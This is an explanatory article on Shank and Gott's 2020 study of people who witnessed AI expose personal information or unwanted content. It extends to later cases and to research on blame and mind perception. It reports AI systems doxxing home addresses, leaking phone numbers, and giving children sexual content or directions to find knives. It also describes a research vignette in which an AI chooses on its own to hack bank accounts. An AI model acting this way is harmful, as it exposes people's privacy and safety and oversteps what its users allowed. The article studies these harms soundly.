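# Shank and Gott's 2020 study of people who witnessed AI expose personal information and undesirable content

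## What the study asked and what its percentages mean

*Exposed by AIs! People Personally Witness Artificial Intelligence Exposing Personal Information* is a study of the moral wrongs that ordinary people report having seen artificial intelligence commit. Daniel Shank, a social psychologist at Missouri University of Science and Technology, and Alexander Gott, then an undergraduate there, published it in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* in May 2020. They collected written accounts of interactions with an AI that respondents had personally witnessed. The most common wrong, at 31%, was exposure of personal information, in which an AI system revealed someone's private information to other people. The second most common, at 20%, was exposure to undesirable content, in which an AI system presented someone with unwanted material such as nudity, violence or profanity.

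Psychologists often study moral judgements about machines through dilemmas they invent, such as a self-driving car that has to "decide" whom to sacrifice. Shank and Gott instead asked whether people personally witness AI committing moral wrongs and, if so, which wrongs and in what situations.

The US Army Research Office funded the work. According to the Missouri S&T news article *S&T researcher examines if AI have a mind of their own* (2020), Shank gathered the accounts in the first year of a three-year project on how people perceive AI, and had moved on to controlled experiments by the time the paper came out. The accounts are therefore more than two years older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and concern the phones, smart speakers and recommendation programs of that period.

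### Moral Foundations Theory

Shank and Gott based their questions on Moral Foundations Theory, which explains patterns of moral judgement across cultures in terms of a few basic concerns, called moral foundations. Its proponents count six foundations, or sometimes five, leaving out liberty. They hold that no foundation can be reduced to another, so a complaint about cheating, for example, is not really a complaint about harm. The theory describes what people regard as a violation, not how they should live.

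Each foundation has a matching violation. Maninger and Shank (2022) set out the pairs in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* and discussed how a machine might commit each violation. The examples below come from their discussion and the scenarios they wrote.

| Foundation | Violation | What the violation covers | Example with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
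| Care | Harm | Physical, emotional or psychological injury; neglect of someone in one's charge | A weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks |
| Fairness | Unfairness | Cheating, discrimination, failure to cooperate when others expect it | A robot cheats at rock, paper, scissors |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Turning on another person or ignoring a duty to one's group | A robotic mascot boos its own school's team |
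| Authority | Subversion | Disrupting a hierarchy or ignoring one's role in it | An automated drone cancels an approved strike |
| Purity (also called sanctity) | Degradation | Disgusting someone, or violating the pure state of a person or thing | A program shows a child explicit sexual material |
| Liberty | Oppression | Dominating others or infringing their rights | Ransomware, though a human is plainly behind it |

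Some of these foundations fit machines better than others. Maninger and Shank point out that harm, unfairness and degradation are wrong because of their outcome, whoever causes it. Betrayal and subversion presuppose a social bond or a place in a hierarchy, and machines seldom have either. They put oppression in the same group because few real situations give a machine the power to dominate anyone. Even so, they report that respondents in the 2020 study chose all six foundations at least some of the time.

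The answer to the first research question is a limited yes, in that people can recall incidents they are willing to place in each category. Respondents classified the incidents themselves, so their answers don't establish whether a given incident really was a betrayal.

### How Shank and Gott gathered the accounts

Each respondent first saw six questions, one for each foundation's violation, and chose one to answer. The questions came in two forms. A victim prompt asked about an interaction with an AI that left someone morally wronged, and an action prompt asked about one in which the AI itself seemed to act immorally. A person can make one of these judgments without the other. For example, a parent whose child hears profanity from a smart speaker may be sure that the child is a victim but have no view on whether the speaker behaved immorally.

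The respondent then wrote an open-ended answer to the chosen question. Finally, the researchers sorted the answers by what had happened in them, and the two kinds of exposure emerged at this stage. The personal-information accounts were linked mainly to liberty and the undesirable-content accounts to purity, but the two kinds of exposure are not themselves moral foundations. Both were prominent under victim prompts and action prompts, so the result does not depend on whether the question was worded as if the machine had done wrong.

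Shank and Gott had already used this format in 2018, in two surveys on perceiving mind in AI. *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence* (Shank and Gott, 2019) documents both in full. The respondents were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker chose one of four prompts, shown in random order, and answered it in an essay box. The raw answers needed a lot of work before they could be reported as percentages.

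Three student coders then scored every answer from 0 to 5 on three points: whether it contained an AI, whether it involved a personal interaction and whether it responded to the prompts. They excluded answers with a low score on any point, included those with high scores on all three and used their judgement on the rest. They agreed on 83.9% of the answers, and two further coders helped to settle the others. The first survey shrank from 183 answers to 159 and the second from 127 to 107, a loss of roughly one answer in seven. These counts come from the 2018 surveys and don't indicate the size of the 2020 study, but they show that this sort of percentage is calculated from a selected set of answers. The coders were checking whether an answer fitted the instructions, not whether the event took place.

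### Shares of accounts, not rates of events

The 31% figure is a share of the accounts people gave. Missouri S&T described it as 31 percent "of respondents", which is equivalent if each respondent gave one account. The figure is not a share of people in general, because anyone who has never seen an AI do anything wrong has no account to give and so isn't counted in the total.

Take two imaginary towns. In the first, 10% of residents have witnessed some moral wrong by an AI; in the second, 60% have. Researchers collect one account from every witness, and in both towns 31% of the accounts concern exposed personal information. The share of all residents who report such an exposure is then

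- 0.10 × 0.31 = 3.1% in the first town,
- 0.60 × 0.31 = 18.6% in the second.

Both towns would produce the same survey result, even though the experience is six times as widespread in one as in the other. To tell them apart, we would need to know what proportion of people have witnessed an AI do anything wrong, and a survey that asks everyone for an example cannot measure that.

Even the 3.1% and 18.6% figures measure what people report. Each witness describes only one incident, so someone who has seen an AI leak a message and also seen one play pornography has to leave one out. Suppose that 31 of 100 witnesses write about a leak, and another 25 have seen a leak but write about something else. Then 56% have seen a leak. The 31% figure is therefore likely to be too low as an estimate of how many witnesses have ever seen one.

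The percentages also don't measure how often exposures happen per device or per hour of use. Shank and Gott argue that the two kinds of exposure may be prominent because they happen often on personal and home devices. This is plausible, but the percentages would look the same if exposures were rare and hard to forget. Settling the point would take a study with a proper denominator, such as one in which a random sample of households kept a diary of every incident for a month.

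Shank and Gott's abstract gives the two shares but not the number of accounts behind them, and that number affects how firmly one can rank them. With 100 accounts, the usual 95% margin around 31% would be about nine percentage points either way, and a lead of eleven points over the second category could well be due to chance. With 300 accounts, the margin would be about five points and chance would be a poor explanation for the lead. Both calculations assume a random sample of people with something to report, which an online survey of volunteers is unlikely to provide.

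### How the prompts and memory shape the result

The list of six moral foundations is probably the most serious worry, because naming a moral concern affects what people remember. In the abstract, Shank and Gott label one of the foundations "liberty/privacy". Privacy is not part of the standard label, and oppression in the theory usually means bullying or domination between people. If the question that respondents saw also mentioned privacy, then one of the six options was close to a request for stories about exposed information, and the large number of such stories is less surprising. That wording would also explain why the liberty foundation, which Maninger and Shank thought machines could rarely violate, goes with the largest category of accounts in the 2020 study. Leaked information hardly fits under liberty unless the word covers a right to privacy as well as freedom from domination.

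Letting participants choose their prompt adds to the difficulty. In the first 2018 survey, 63 of the 159 usable answers responded to the prompt about an AI doing something unexpected or surprising, and only 20 to the one about sophisticated decisions or planning. In the second, 50 of 107 responded to the prompt about an AI that someone mistook for a human, and 14 to the one about an AI that seemed to feel pain, pleasure or distress. People may have chosen the popular prompts because they had experienced more of those events, or because surprises are easier to tell stories about. We can't tell from the counts how much each reason mattered, and the same problem applies to the choice among six moral foundations.

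The study's percentages also depend on what people are able to notice. Maninger and Shank list programs that discriminate by race or gender in decisions on loans, housing and hiring. An applicant whom such a program turns down usually sees only the rejection. If screening software in a city wrongly rejected a thousand applicants in a year and smart speakers sent fifty private messages to the wrong person, the leaks might produce dozens of firsthand accounts and the rejections almost none. Low numbers for unfairness in a study of this kind would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems treat people fairly.

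Respondents also decide what counts as AI. For the 2018 surveys, Shank and Gott defined an "artificial agent" for them as "any computer, computer program, device, app, machine, robot, bot, or sim" that met at least one further criterion. It had to behave in a way that would be intelligent in a human, learn, generalise from limited information, or simply make connections between otherwise disconnected people or information. By the last criterion, a phone that copies photographs to the family tablet might qualify, though few engineers would call it AI. A "personal interaction" could also be one that a friend or relative had. Definitions this wide suit research on what people perceive, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about machine learning in particular, because some of the wrongs may have been caused by an ordinary sharing setting.

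Respondents can also be wrong about the cause of what they report. Someone who sees an advertisement for flights after talking about a holiday may conclude that their phone was listening, even though the advertiser used an earlier web search. Such an account is good evidence of what the person believes happened, but much weaker evidence of what the device did.

Recruitment may also have skewed the sample in this direction. The team told potential participants what the 2018 surveys were about, which is fair to the workers but attracts people who already have a story. If it recruited the same way for the 2020 study, the accounts over-represent people with a grievance or a good anecdote.

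### Firsthand accounts and invented scenarios

Still, firsthand accounts can reveal wrongs that researchers haven't thought of, while the usual alternative, scenarios written by researchers, cannot. Maninger and Shank's 18 machine scenarios are a careful example of that method. They adapted them from stories about human wrongdoers that other psychologists had tested, keeping a story only if at least 60% of participants assigned it to the intended moral foundation and no more than 20% to any other. They then changed the wrongdoer to a machine. This allows a direct comparison between a person and a machine that do the same thing, which a collection of anecdotes can't offer, but it makes the scenarios less realistic. By their own account, a number of the scenarios were at or beyond what machines of the time could do, including one about an automated judge with a conflict of interest.

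Some later research still uses invented scenarios. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) used seven, which the researcher wrote with ChatGPT 3.5 and showed to participants over Zoom as screenshots of a chat. Participants knew the exchanges were not real but had to treat them as real for the conversation. Respondents in the 2020 study instead described incidents from their own experience.

Using real events does not solve the problem if the researcher still chooses them. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven incidents that the media had publicised. Among participants who read a version in which the violation occurred, only 43.5% said they were sure that a moral violation had taken place, so more than half were judging an event they were not sure was wrong. A firsthand account starts from the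 respondent's own sense that something was wrong, except to the extent that the prompt suggested it.

Researchers can also work from incident databases. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), for example, draws on 321 privacy-related incidents involving AI products and services. A database can document a case better than a paragraph written from memory, and it can include harms that no single victim could see. But it includes only incidents that somebody thought worth recording. A smart speaker reading a private message aloud in front of a visitor would seldom make the news, and asking people is almost the only way to learn about it.

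## The two kinds of exposure

AI can expose a person's information to others, or it can expose a person to material they did not want. The difference affects who notices. Someone who hears profanity from a smart speaker knows at once, but someone whose message went to the wrong colleague may find out weeks later or never.

Shank and Gott reported who was on the receiving end and how the exposure came about:

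| | Exposure of personal information | Exposure to undesirable content |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts | 31% | 20% |
| Who received it | Colleagues, close relations, people online | People in general, often children |
| Routes | Sharing across devices; people being near audio devices; simple accidents | People being near audio devices; action that seemed purposeful |
| Associated foundation | Liberty | Purity |

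### How personal information got out

Sharing across devices can expose personal information even when the software works as intended. A person signs in to one account on a phone, a laptop and the family tablet, and the account copies photos, messages and browsing history to all three. The software treats them as one user's devices, but a husband or daughter also uses the tablet. The owner probably agreed to the copying at some point without thinking about who else looks at each screen.

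An audio device can expose the people near it in two ways. Its microphone may pick up talk that nobody meant to record, or its loudspeaker may read out a message to whoever is in the room. People can't turn a loudspeaker's sound away from others the way they can tilt a phone screen.

In a well-known case from May 2018, which is not part of the study, an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, accidentally recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The Echo is a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon said it had misinterpreted the couple's conversation several times in a row. It registered one word as "Alexa" and switched on, then registered a later phrase as a request to send a message and asked aloud who should get it. It matched more background talk to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation and registered another scrap of talk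 as "right".

The Portland case also suggests why colleagues and relatives are among the recipients. A device sends messages to the contacts stored on it, and the people within earshot are mostly family and guests. Exposure to colleagues and relatives is also often the most damaging. News that someone is looking for a new job is useful to their manager but not to a stranger.

### How undesirable content reached people

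The unwanted material in the accounts included nudity, pornography, violence and profanity. Maninger and Shank cite the study for examples of recommendation programs that showed objectionable content to children and bots that used foul language. They also cite it, along with 2018 press coverage, for examples of smart home devices that laughed without prompting and scared children. Laughter is neither obscene nor violent, so if the researchers counted it as undesirable content, the category was broader than the four types of material listed in the abstract.

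Recommendation programs are a likely example of action that seemed purposeful. When a program selects and plays a video that nobody in the room asked for, it can look like a choice to a parent, whether or not the parent thinks the program has a mind.

Le, Huang and colleagues (2021) later documented the audio route in detail in *SkillBot*, a study of "skills", the voice apps that outside developers publish for Alexa. Their program sent a request to each skill, analysed the reply and generated a follow-up, because risky material does not always appear in the first exchange. They found that 28 of 3,434 skills for children contained inappropriate content or asked for personal information. One, in Amazon's Kids category, included the line "You're so ugly you'd scare the crap out of the toilet." The 28 are less than 1% of the total, but they come from a part of the store with stricter rules than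 the rest.

A child can also open a skill outside the children's category by accident. Le and colleagues found 4,487 voice commands that two or more skills shared. Of these, 581 worked for both a children's skill and one outside the category, and in 27% of those cases Alexa gave priority to the skill outside it. Skills have no installation step that would alert a parent, and many devices don't show which skill is running.

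Children are easy to expose in this way because a smart speaker in a shared room responds to anyone within earshot, and Amazon's parental controls were off by default on the ordinary Echo. An adult who hears a speaker swear will probably forget it, but may remember for years that a four-year-old heard it. Children may therefore appear often in the accounts partly because adults consider their exposure worse and remember it, not only because it happens more.

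### Privacy and the liberty foundation

Maninger and Shank's definition of a liberty violation includes both infringing people's rights and dominating them, so whether a leak qualifies depends on which part one applies. A tablet that shows a woman's photographs to her brother, for example, may infringe her rights without dominating anyone.

Their own scenarios concern domination. In one, an aptitude program forces a girl to enrol as a pre-med student, and in another, an automated HR system bans bright colours at work. Neither involves a leak, and participants often did not see even these as oppression. In the second of two experiments, some participants read about a machine and others about a person doing the same thing. Only 34.4% classified the machine's act as oppression, compared with 52.7% for the person's. A further 31.1% put the machine's act under some other foundation, compared with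 12.1% for the person's.

These participants read about an event and then picked a moral foundation, whereas Shank and Gott's respondents started from the foundation. The 2020 study's link between leaks and liberty is therefore only weak evidence that people who hear about a leak would call it a violation of liberty.

The definition of liberty affects the 31% only if it changes the question that respondents see. Suppose a smart speaker reads out a message about a job interview in front of its owner's manager. The owner could report this under liberty because she lost control of the information, under care because it hurt her, or even under loyalty if she felt betrayed by a device she relied on. If researchers later move her account to another foundation, the 31% stays the same because the account still describes exposed personal information. But if the liberty question asks only about domination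 and bullying, she may not think of the incident and may write about something else, which would lower the 31%.

Purity is easier to apply, since Maninger and Shank themselves use explicit or violent media shown to children as a main example of how machines degrade people. But its boundaries are loose, and a parent whose child has seen a violent video might just as well complain of harm. In their second experiment, 42.6% of participants classified the machine's supposedly degrading acts as degradation, and 50.3% did so for a person's, a gap that could be due to chance. The scenarios also differed greatly from the 2020 accounts. In one, a robot in a morgue charged its spare battery on top of a dead body.

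### A private message read aloud to a child

Both definitions can apply to a single event. Suppose a smart speaker in the kitchen reads a parent's private message aloud while a child is in the room. This exposes the parent's personal information to a close relation through an audio device, and it may expose the sender's too.

Whether the child has also been wronged depends on the message. If it confirms a dental appointment, the child has heard nothing objectionable. If it is sexual, the child has been exposed to undesirable content, and the event is both kinds of exposure. A message about the parent's cancer diagnosis is harder to classify. The child did not want to hear it, so it fits the wording of the definition, but it has little in common with pornography or profanity. It seems better to treat it only as exposed personal information, because otherwise any bad news would count as undesirable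 content.

Cases like this affect whether the percentages can be added. If Shank and Gott put each account in a single category, someone had to decide whether the parent's secret or what the child heard mattered more, probably based on what the respondent emphasized. If they allowed both categories, the 31% and the 20% overlap, so fewer than 51% of accounts concerned exposure.

Some privacy complaints fit neither kind. Le and colleagues describe a children's skill called "Shape Game" that asks the user's age. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay lists data collection among the potential harms of AI toys. Collecting a child's age may be wrong, but it is not exposure until the information reaches other people.

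A real incident from 2026 raises the same issue. OECD's *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes comments to a four-year-old girl in Texas as sexually inappropriate and invasive of privacy. According to WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing*, Amazon traced the event to a feature that uses the device's camera to describe what is in view. Amazon said it stores no images from this feature and blocks it when a child profile is in use. If so, there is no sign that information about the girl reached anyone else, and the incident counts as exposure to undesirable content, even though much of the alarm was about privacy.

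### Chatbots that give out addresses and phone numbers

By 2025 an AI system could expose someone who had never used it. In December, Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* described a test by the technology site Futurism. Its reporters typed the names of 33 private individuals into Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Grok immediately gave a correct and current home address for ten of them, an old home address for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of someone else. It often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names that the reporters had not asked for, and it refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

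The same week, Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that Grok had apparently posted the address of Portnoy, founder of the media company Barstool Sports, on the social network X. Millions of strangers could have seen it, far more than a misdirected voice message could reach.

Live web search is one new way for AI to expose personal information. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) notes that some of the home addresses in Futurism's screenshots were credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. A determined stalker could already search such sites, but they are crowded and confusing. Grok did the searching and matched the results with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

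Sherman also asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused, but the question named nobody, so this was an easier test than Futurism's. When Sherman asked where else one could look, Gemini listed several people-search sites, and ChatGPT named ten data brokers after one more request. Such answers can lead to an exposure, but they fall just outside the definition because the chatbot itself has revealed nothing about anyone.

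Training data is another new route to exposure. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and a model can sometimes reproduce a phone number from that text without searching. Persuading a website to delete the number may remove it from later searches, but not from a model that has already learned it.

It is often hard to tell from the outside which route exposed the information. In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article covered research in progress by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) then described a reporter's own experience, in which the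 address and phone number were both out of date. They could have come from old training data or from an old web page.

Chatbots can also expose someone nobody was looking for. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. Customers of pharmacies and other businesses had asked the two chatbots for a contact number and were given the engineer's. This resembles the simple accidents in the 2020 study, except that the victim had no connection with the system that made the mistake. The engineer found out only because people got in touch. If a stranger looks up someone's address and says nothing, the victim cannot give a firsthand account because they do not know it happened.

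A chatbot can expose an address that is already on a public website, because exposure depends on who receives the information. If Grok gives the address to someone who would never have found it otherwise, that person is a new recipient. One objection is that such an address is not private, and Gizmodo recalls that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone numbers and addresses to every home. Sherman replies to this kind of argument by comparing a public record in a filing cabinet with a broker's website. To read the record, someone must know roughly where the person lives, go to a government office and request it, whereas the website requires little more than a name.

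### Toys and assistants that gave children unsuitable material

In 2021, after the original study but before today's chatbots, a 10-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested touching a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted phone charger, Nautilus recounts. The dare was already circulating on social media, and Alexa retrieved it because the words matched her request. In a sense, the girl got what she wanted, since she had asked for a challenge. For a child, "unwanted" therefore has to mean material that a responsible parent would not want the child to have.

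AI toys go further, because their language models compose new sentences instead of retrieving old ones. In 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested four toys that companies market to children between 3 and 12, as Data Privacy + Security Insider reports. Some discussed sexually explicit topics at length or gave advice on where to find matches and knives. PIRG wrote that one toy kept "introducing new ideas we had not brought up" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A reviewer can in principle read the developer's script for a voice app before a child hears it, but these toys have no such script because they make up their replies.

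Long conversations are another new risk. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers. The $120 panda also listed ten places to find knives in the house. The two toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, so a parent who tries out such a toy for five minutes may not see these failures.

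In these tests, unlike in firsthand accounts, adult researchers were looking for failures and kept talking until they found some, so the results show what a toy can produce, not how often children hear it. A January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, judged more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). That share depends on what the testers asked, so it doesn't show how often children hear such responses either.

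Companies have corrected individual products quickly. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that a day after PIRG published the results of its 2025 tests, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the teddy bear Kumma, for violating OpenAI's policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time, and when PIRG checked again the following month, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that the panda and the bunny failed similar tests a year later, and that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged.

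## Whether people blame the AI or see a mind in it

An Amazon Echo in Portland sent a couple's conversation to one of the husband's employees. People who hear this story can judge its wrongness, or how morally bad the event was regardless of who caused it. They can also judge blame, or how much a particular actor, such as the Echo, Amazon or the couple, is at fault. Mind perception is how much they see the Echo as able to think, intend or feel.

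These judgements can vary independently. A listener could find the leak outrageous, blame Amazon entirely and see no mind in the Echo. Another might think the couple was wronged but blame nobody, because no one could have foreseen such a series of misheard words.

The 2020 study mainly concerns wrongness, since its respondents wrote about events they thought were wrong. The abstract reports no ratings of how bad those events were, or of blame or mind. Respondents who answered an action prompt accepted a question worded as if the AI had done wrong, but they may still have blamed the manufacturer. Shank and Gott come closest to a finding about mind when they remark that undesirable content sometimes reached people through "seemly purposeful action" (presumably a slip for "seemingly"), but this describes how an event looked, not whether anyone saw a mind behind it.

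### Mind ratings from the 2018 surveys

Shank and Gott did measure mind perception in their 2018 surveys. The 266 respondents whose answers they kept rated the AI they had described on 16 statements, from 1 to 5. The averages for six of them were:

| Statement about the AI | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| It can act in order to meet its goals | 3.21 | 3.62 |
| It can plan actions | 3.29 | 3.42 |
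| It has intentions | 2.48 | 2.97 |
| It has a mind of its own | 2.26 | 2.53 |
| It can feel distress | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| It can experience emotional pain or pleasure | 1.48 | 1.92 |

Respondents were fairly willing to say the AI had plans and goals, less willing to say it had intentions, and mostly unwilling to say it had feelings. The surveys asked specifically for encounters with AIs that seemed to have minds, so ratings for ordinary encounters would probably be lower. For example, if a smart speaker played an obscene song, a parent could think it was trying to find the song their child asked for but didn't mean to offend anyone.

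In *Feeling Our Way to Machine Minds*, Shank, Graves and colleagues (2019) found that most respondents mentioned their own feelings in these accounts, including surprise, amusement, unease and confusion. They argue that such feelings arise as people try to reconcile the idea of a programmed device with behaviour that resembles a human mind. If so, a parent alarmed by a speaker that laughs in the night may only be unsure what to make of it, so the alarm is weak evidence that the parent thinks the speaker has a mind.

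### Real incidents with a person in the machine's place

Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, came closer to testing how people judge incidents like those in the 2020 study. They took earlier research participants' reports of real encounters in which an AI committed a moral wrong, and wrote nearly identical versions with a human wrongdoer. In the first of two experiments, participants judged the humans more wrong, intentional and blameworthy than the AIs.

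The second experiment produced the same result and tested whether people judge a machine less harshly because it doesn't occur to them how they would judge a person. Wilson and colleagues showed participants the contrasting scenario too, so that someone rating the AI version also saw the human one, or the reverse. This had no significant effect on the judgements. The difference in how people judge AI and humans therefore seems deliberate, although the experiment can't rule out a small effect from seeing both scenarios.

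In their written explanations, participants often described the AIs as programmed and therefore as not intending what happened. They saw the humans as acting deliberately and as fully responsible, unless they thought the behaviour was a mistake, in which case they did not hold the person morally culpable. Both "it was programmed" and "it was a mistake" work as excuses, but the first raises the question of who did the programming. Someone will ask that if an automated phone line reads a patient's test results to the wrong caller because of its programming, whereas if a receptionist does so by mistake, the matter may end there.

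These encounters may have come from the 2020 study, but Wilson and colleagues attribute them only to "previous research" in their abstract. The 2020 accounts are a plausible source because Shank worked on both projects and the same Army grant supported them. The 2018 surveys are another, because they also asked respondents about moral violations in the encounters, and Shank and Gott suggested that other researchers adapt the answers for experiments. Until someone confirms the link, the result is good evidence about real AI wrongs in general but only indirect evidence about exposure.

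### Malle's theory of blame

The psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a theory in 2014 that helps to explain why people excuse machines. In their theory, people first establish that something bad happened and that the actor caused it, then consider whether the actor meant to. If so, they blame the actor less for having a good reason. If not, they blame the actor less when the actor had no obligation to prevent the outcome or could not have prevented it.

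Suppose an office assistant accidentally sends a colleague's medical letter to the whole department. The assistant did not intend this but had a duty to check the address and could easily have checked it, so the blame is considerable. If a mail program fills in the wrong address by itself, many people would doubt that a program can have duties, or that this one could have done anything else. The theory then predicts little blame for the program, even though the whole department has still read the letter.

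Maninger and Shank used the theory in their second experiment, in which 281 participants each judged six scenarios, one for each moral foundation, with either machines or people as the wrongdoers.

| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.56 |
| Blame (1 to 5) | 2.34 | 3.88 |
| Ability to change the outcome (1 to 4) | 2.01 | 3.60 |
| Share of ratings that called the act intentional | 44.2% | 81.7% |

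Participants judged the behaviour almost as wrong when a machine did it as when a person did, but they blamed the machine much less. The gap in blame was about ten times the gap in wrongness.

Maninger and Shank then compared machines and people whom participants had rated alike on ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness. Most of the gap in blame disappeared, as Malle's theory would predict. But participants rated blame before they answered the questions on ability and intention, so some may have chosen those answers to justify their blame rating.

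The exception was unfairness, for which a machine received more blame than a person with the same ratings on the other questions. People may still blame unfair humans more overall, since they usually see humans as more intentional. *How Humans Judge Machines* likewise reports experiments in which people judged humans more harshly than machines for unfairness, and differences in how much intention people saw in each explained most of the effect.

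For five of the six moral foundations, blame rose less steeply with wrongness for machines than for people, but the difference was not significant for harm. Maninger and Shank conclude that machines receive fuller blame when they directly harm someone. They also call blame for harm equivalent between machines and people, which seems too strong because the analysis compares actors with matching ratings, and participants seldom credited machines with as much ability or intention as people.

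None of the scenarios involved a privacy leak or unwanted media content. The closest were an image-labelling website that identified a woman's selfie as an overweight bulldog and a robot in a strip club that offered oral sex for money. Real leaks often look like accidents, so the share of people who call them intentional might be far below 44.2%, and people might blame the device less too. But a leak that makes someone lose a job is a direct harm, which could increase blame.

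### Blame and mind in newer systems

These experiments predate ChatGPT, and people might see more mind in a system that can hold a conversation. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. Each participant rated half of them. No AI averaged more than 40 for planning and self-control, or more than 17 for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and ChatGPT's score for pain and pleasure did not differ significantly from the rock's.

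The AIs scored higher on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Ladak and colleagues measured this by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much the entity would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 23. A self-driving Tesla scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored close to a cat. All 14 systems scored far below a corporation.

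Perceived mind predicted moral agency only weakly, with the two mind scores together accounting for about 11% of the variation. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had the highest score for planning and self-control, yet only two AIs scored lower on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people also consider how much damage a system could do, such as a car killing someone. However, participants gave opinions about systems in general rather than judging a specific incident, such as ChatGPT giving out a particular person's phone number.

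Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested which descriptions make people see more mind in AI. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about a fictional assistant named Corion. In the first, describing Corion as setting its own goals and acting independently raised ratings of its mind by about 28 points out of 100, compared with a description that denied this. In the second, describing Corion as able to sense and feel raised them by about 45 points. But only autonomy consistently made people see AI as more harmful, while sentience affected perceived harm in just one of three experiments.

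In the story, Corion's boss tells it that it has been blamed for a mistake, but Pauketat and colleagues do not report how much the participants blamed Corion. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) measured how blame changed as an AI's autonomy increased. Their British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the AI an average blame score of 47 out of 100 and the user 87. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's score rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference.

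Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The person received a blame rating of 87 for following the order, compared with 47 for the AI, and 94 for choosing to hack, compared with 74 for the AI. The older finding that people blame an AI less than a human who does the same thing therefore still holds for a more autonomous AI, although they can blame the AI more than the human who was using it.

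Something similar could happen with exposure. If a smart speaker reads messages aloud because its owner turned that feature on, people may mostly blame the owner. If it picks a violent video after a child asks for a cartoon, they may blame the speaker more. But hacking a bank is a crime, and many exposures come from misheard commands, which are much harder to describe as a choice.

### Whether blaming the AI protects its maker

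Maninger and Shank worry that an AI could serve as a scapegoat. If people blame the machine for a direct harm, they may attribute the event to a glitch in one unit, poor maintenance or even something the victim did, and the manufacturer may escape scrutiny. They also see a danger in excusing the machine, because people may then fail to blame anyone who deserves it.

An AI could still serve as a scapegoat for a company even though people blame it less than they would blame a human in the same role. Whether it shields the company depends on how people divide blame for the same event between the AI and the company. Even a modest amount of blame for a speaker could matter if its manufacturer would otherwise have received it.

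Shank and DeSanti's experiment on publicised incidents gives the worry some support. In one incident, an AI beauty contest judge selected mostly light-skinned winners. Participants who read a version with a moral violation attributed more wrongness to the AI than those who read a version without one, but not more to the organisation, the programmer or the users. Participants who saw more mind in the AI also attributed more intention and wrongness to it. Wrongness attributed to a particular actor is close to what other studies call blame. However, the first result only compares versions, so participants may have found fault with the organisation for letting software judge beauty, whichever version they read.

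Other evidence suggests that people do hold humans responsible for what an AI does. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story included a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. With the developer in the story, they held the user less responsible, but their ratings of the AI were largely unchanged.

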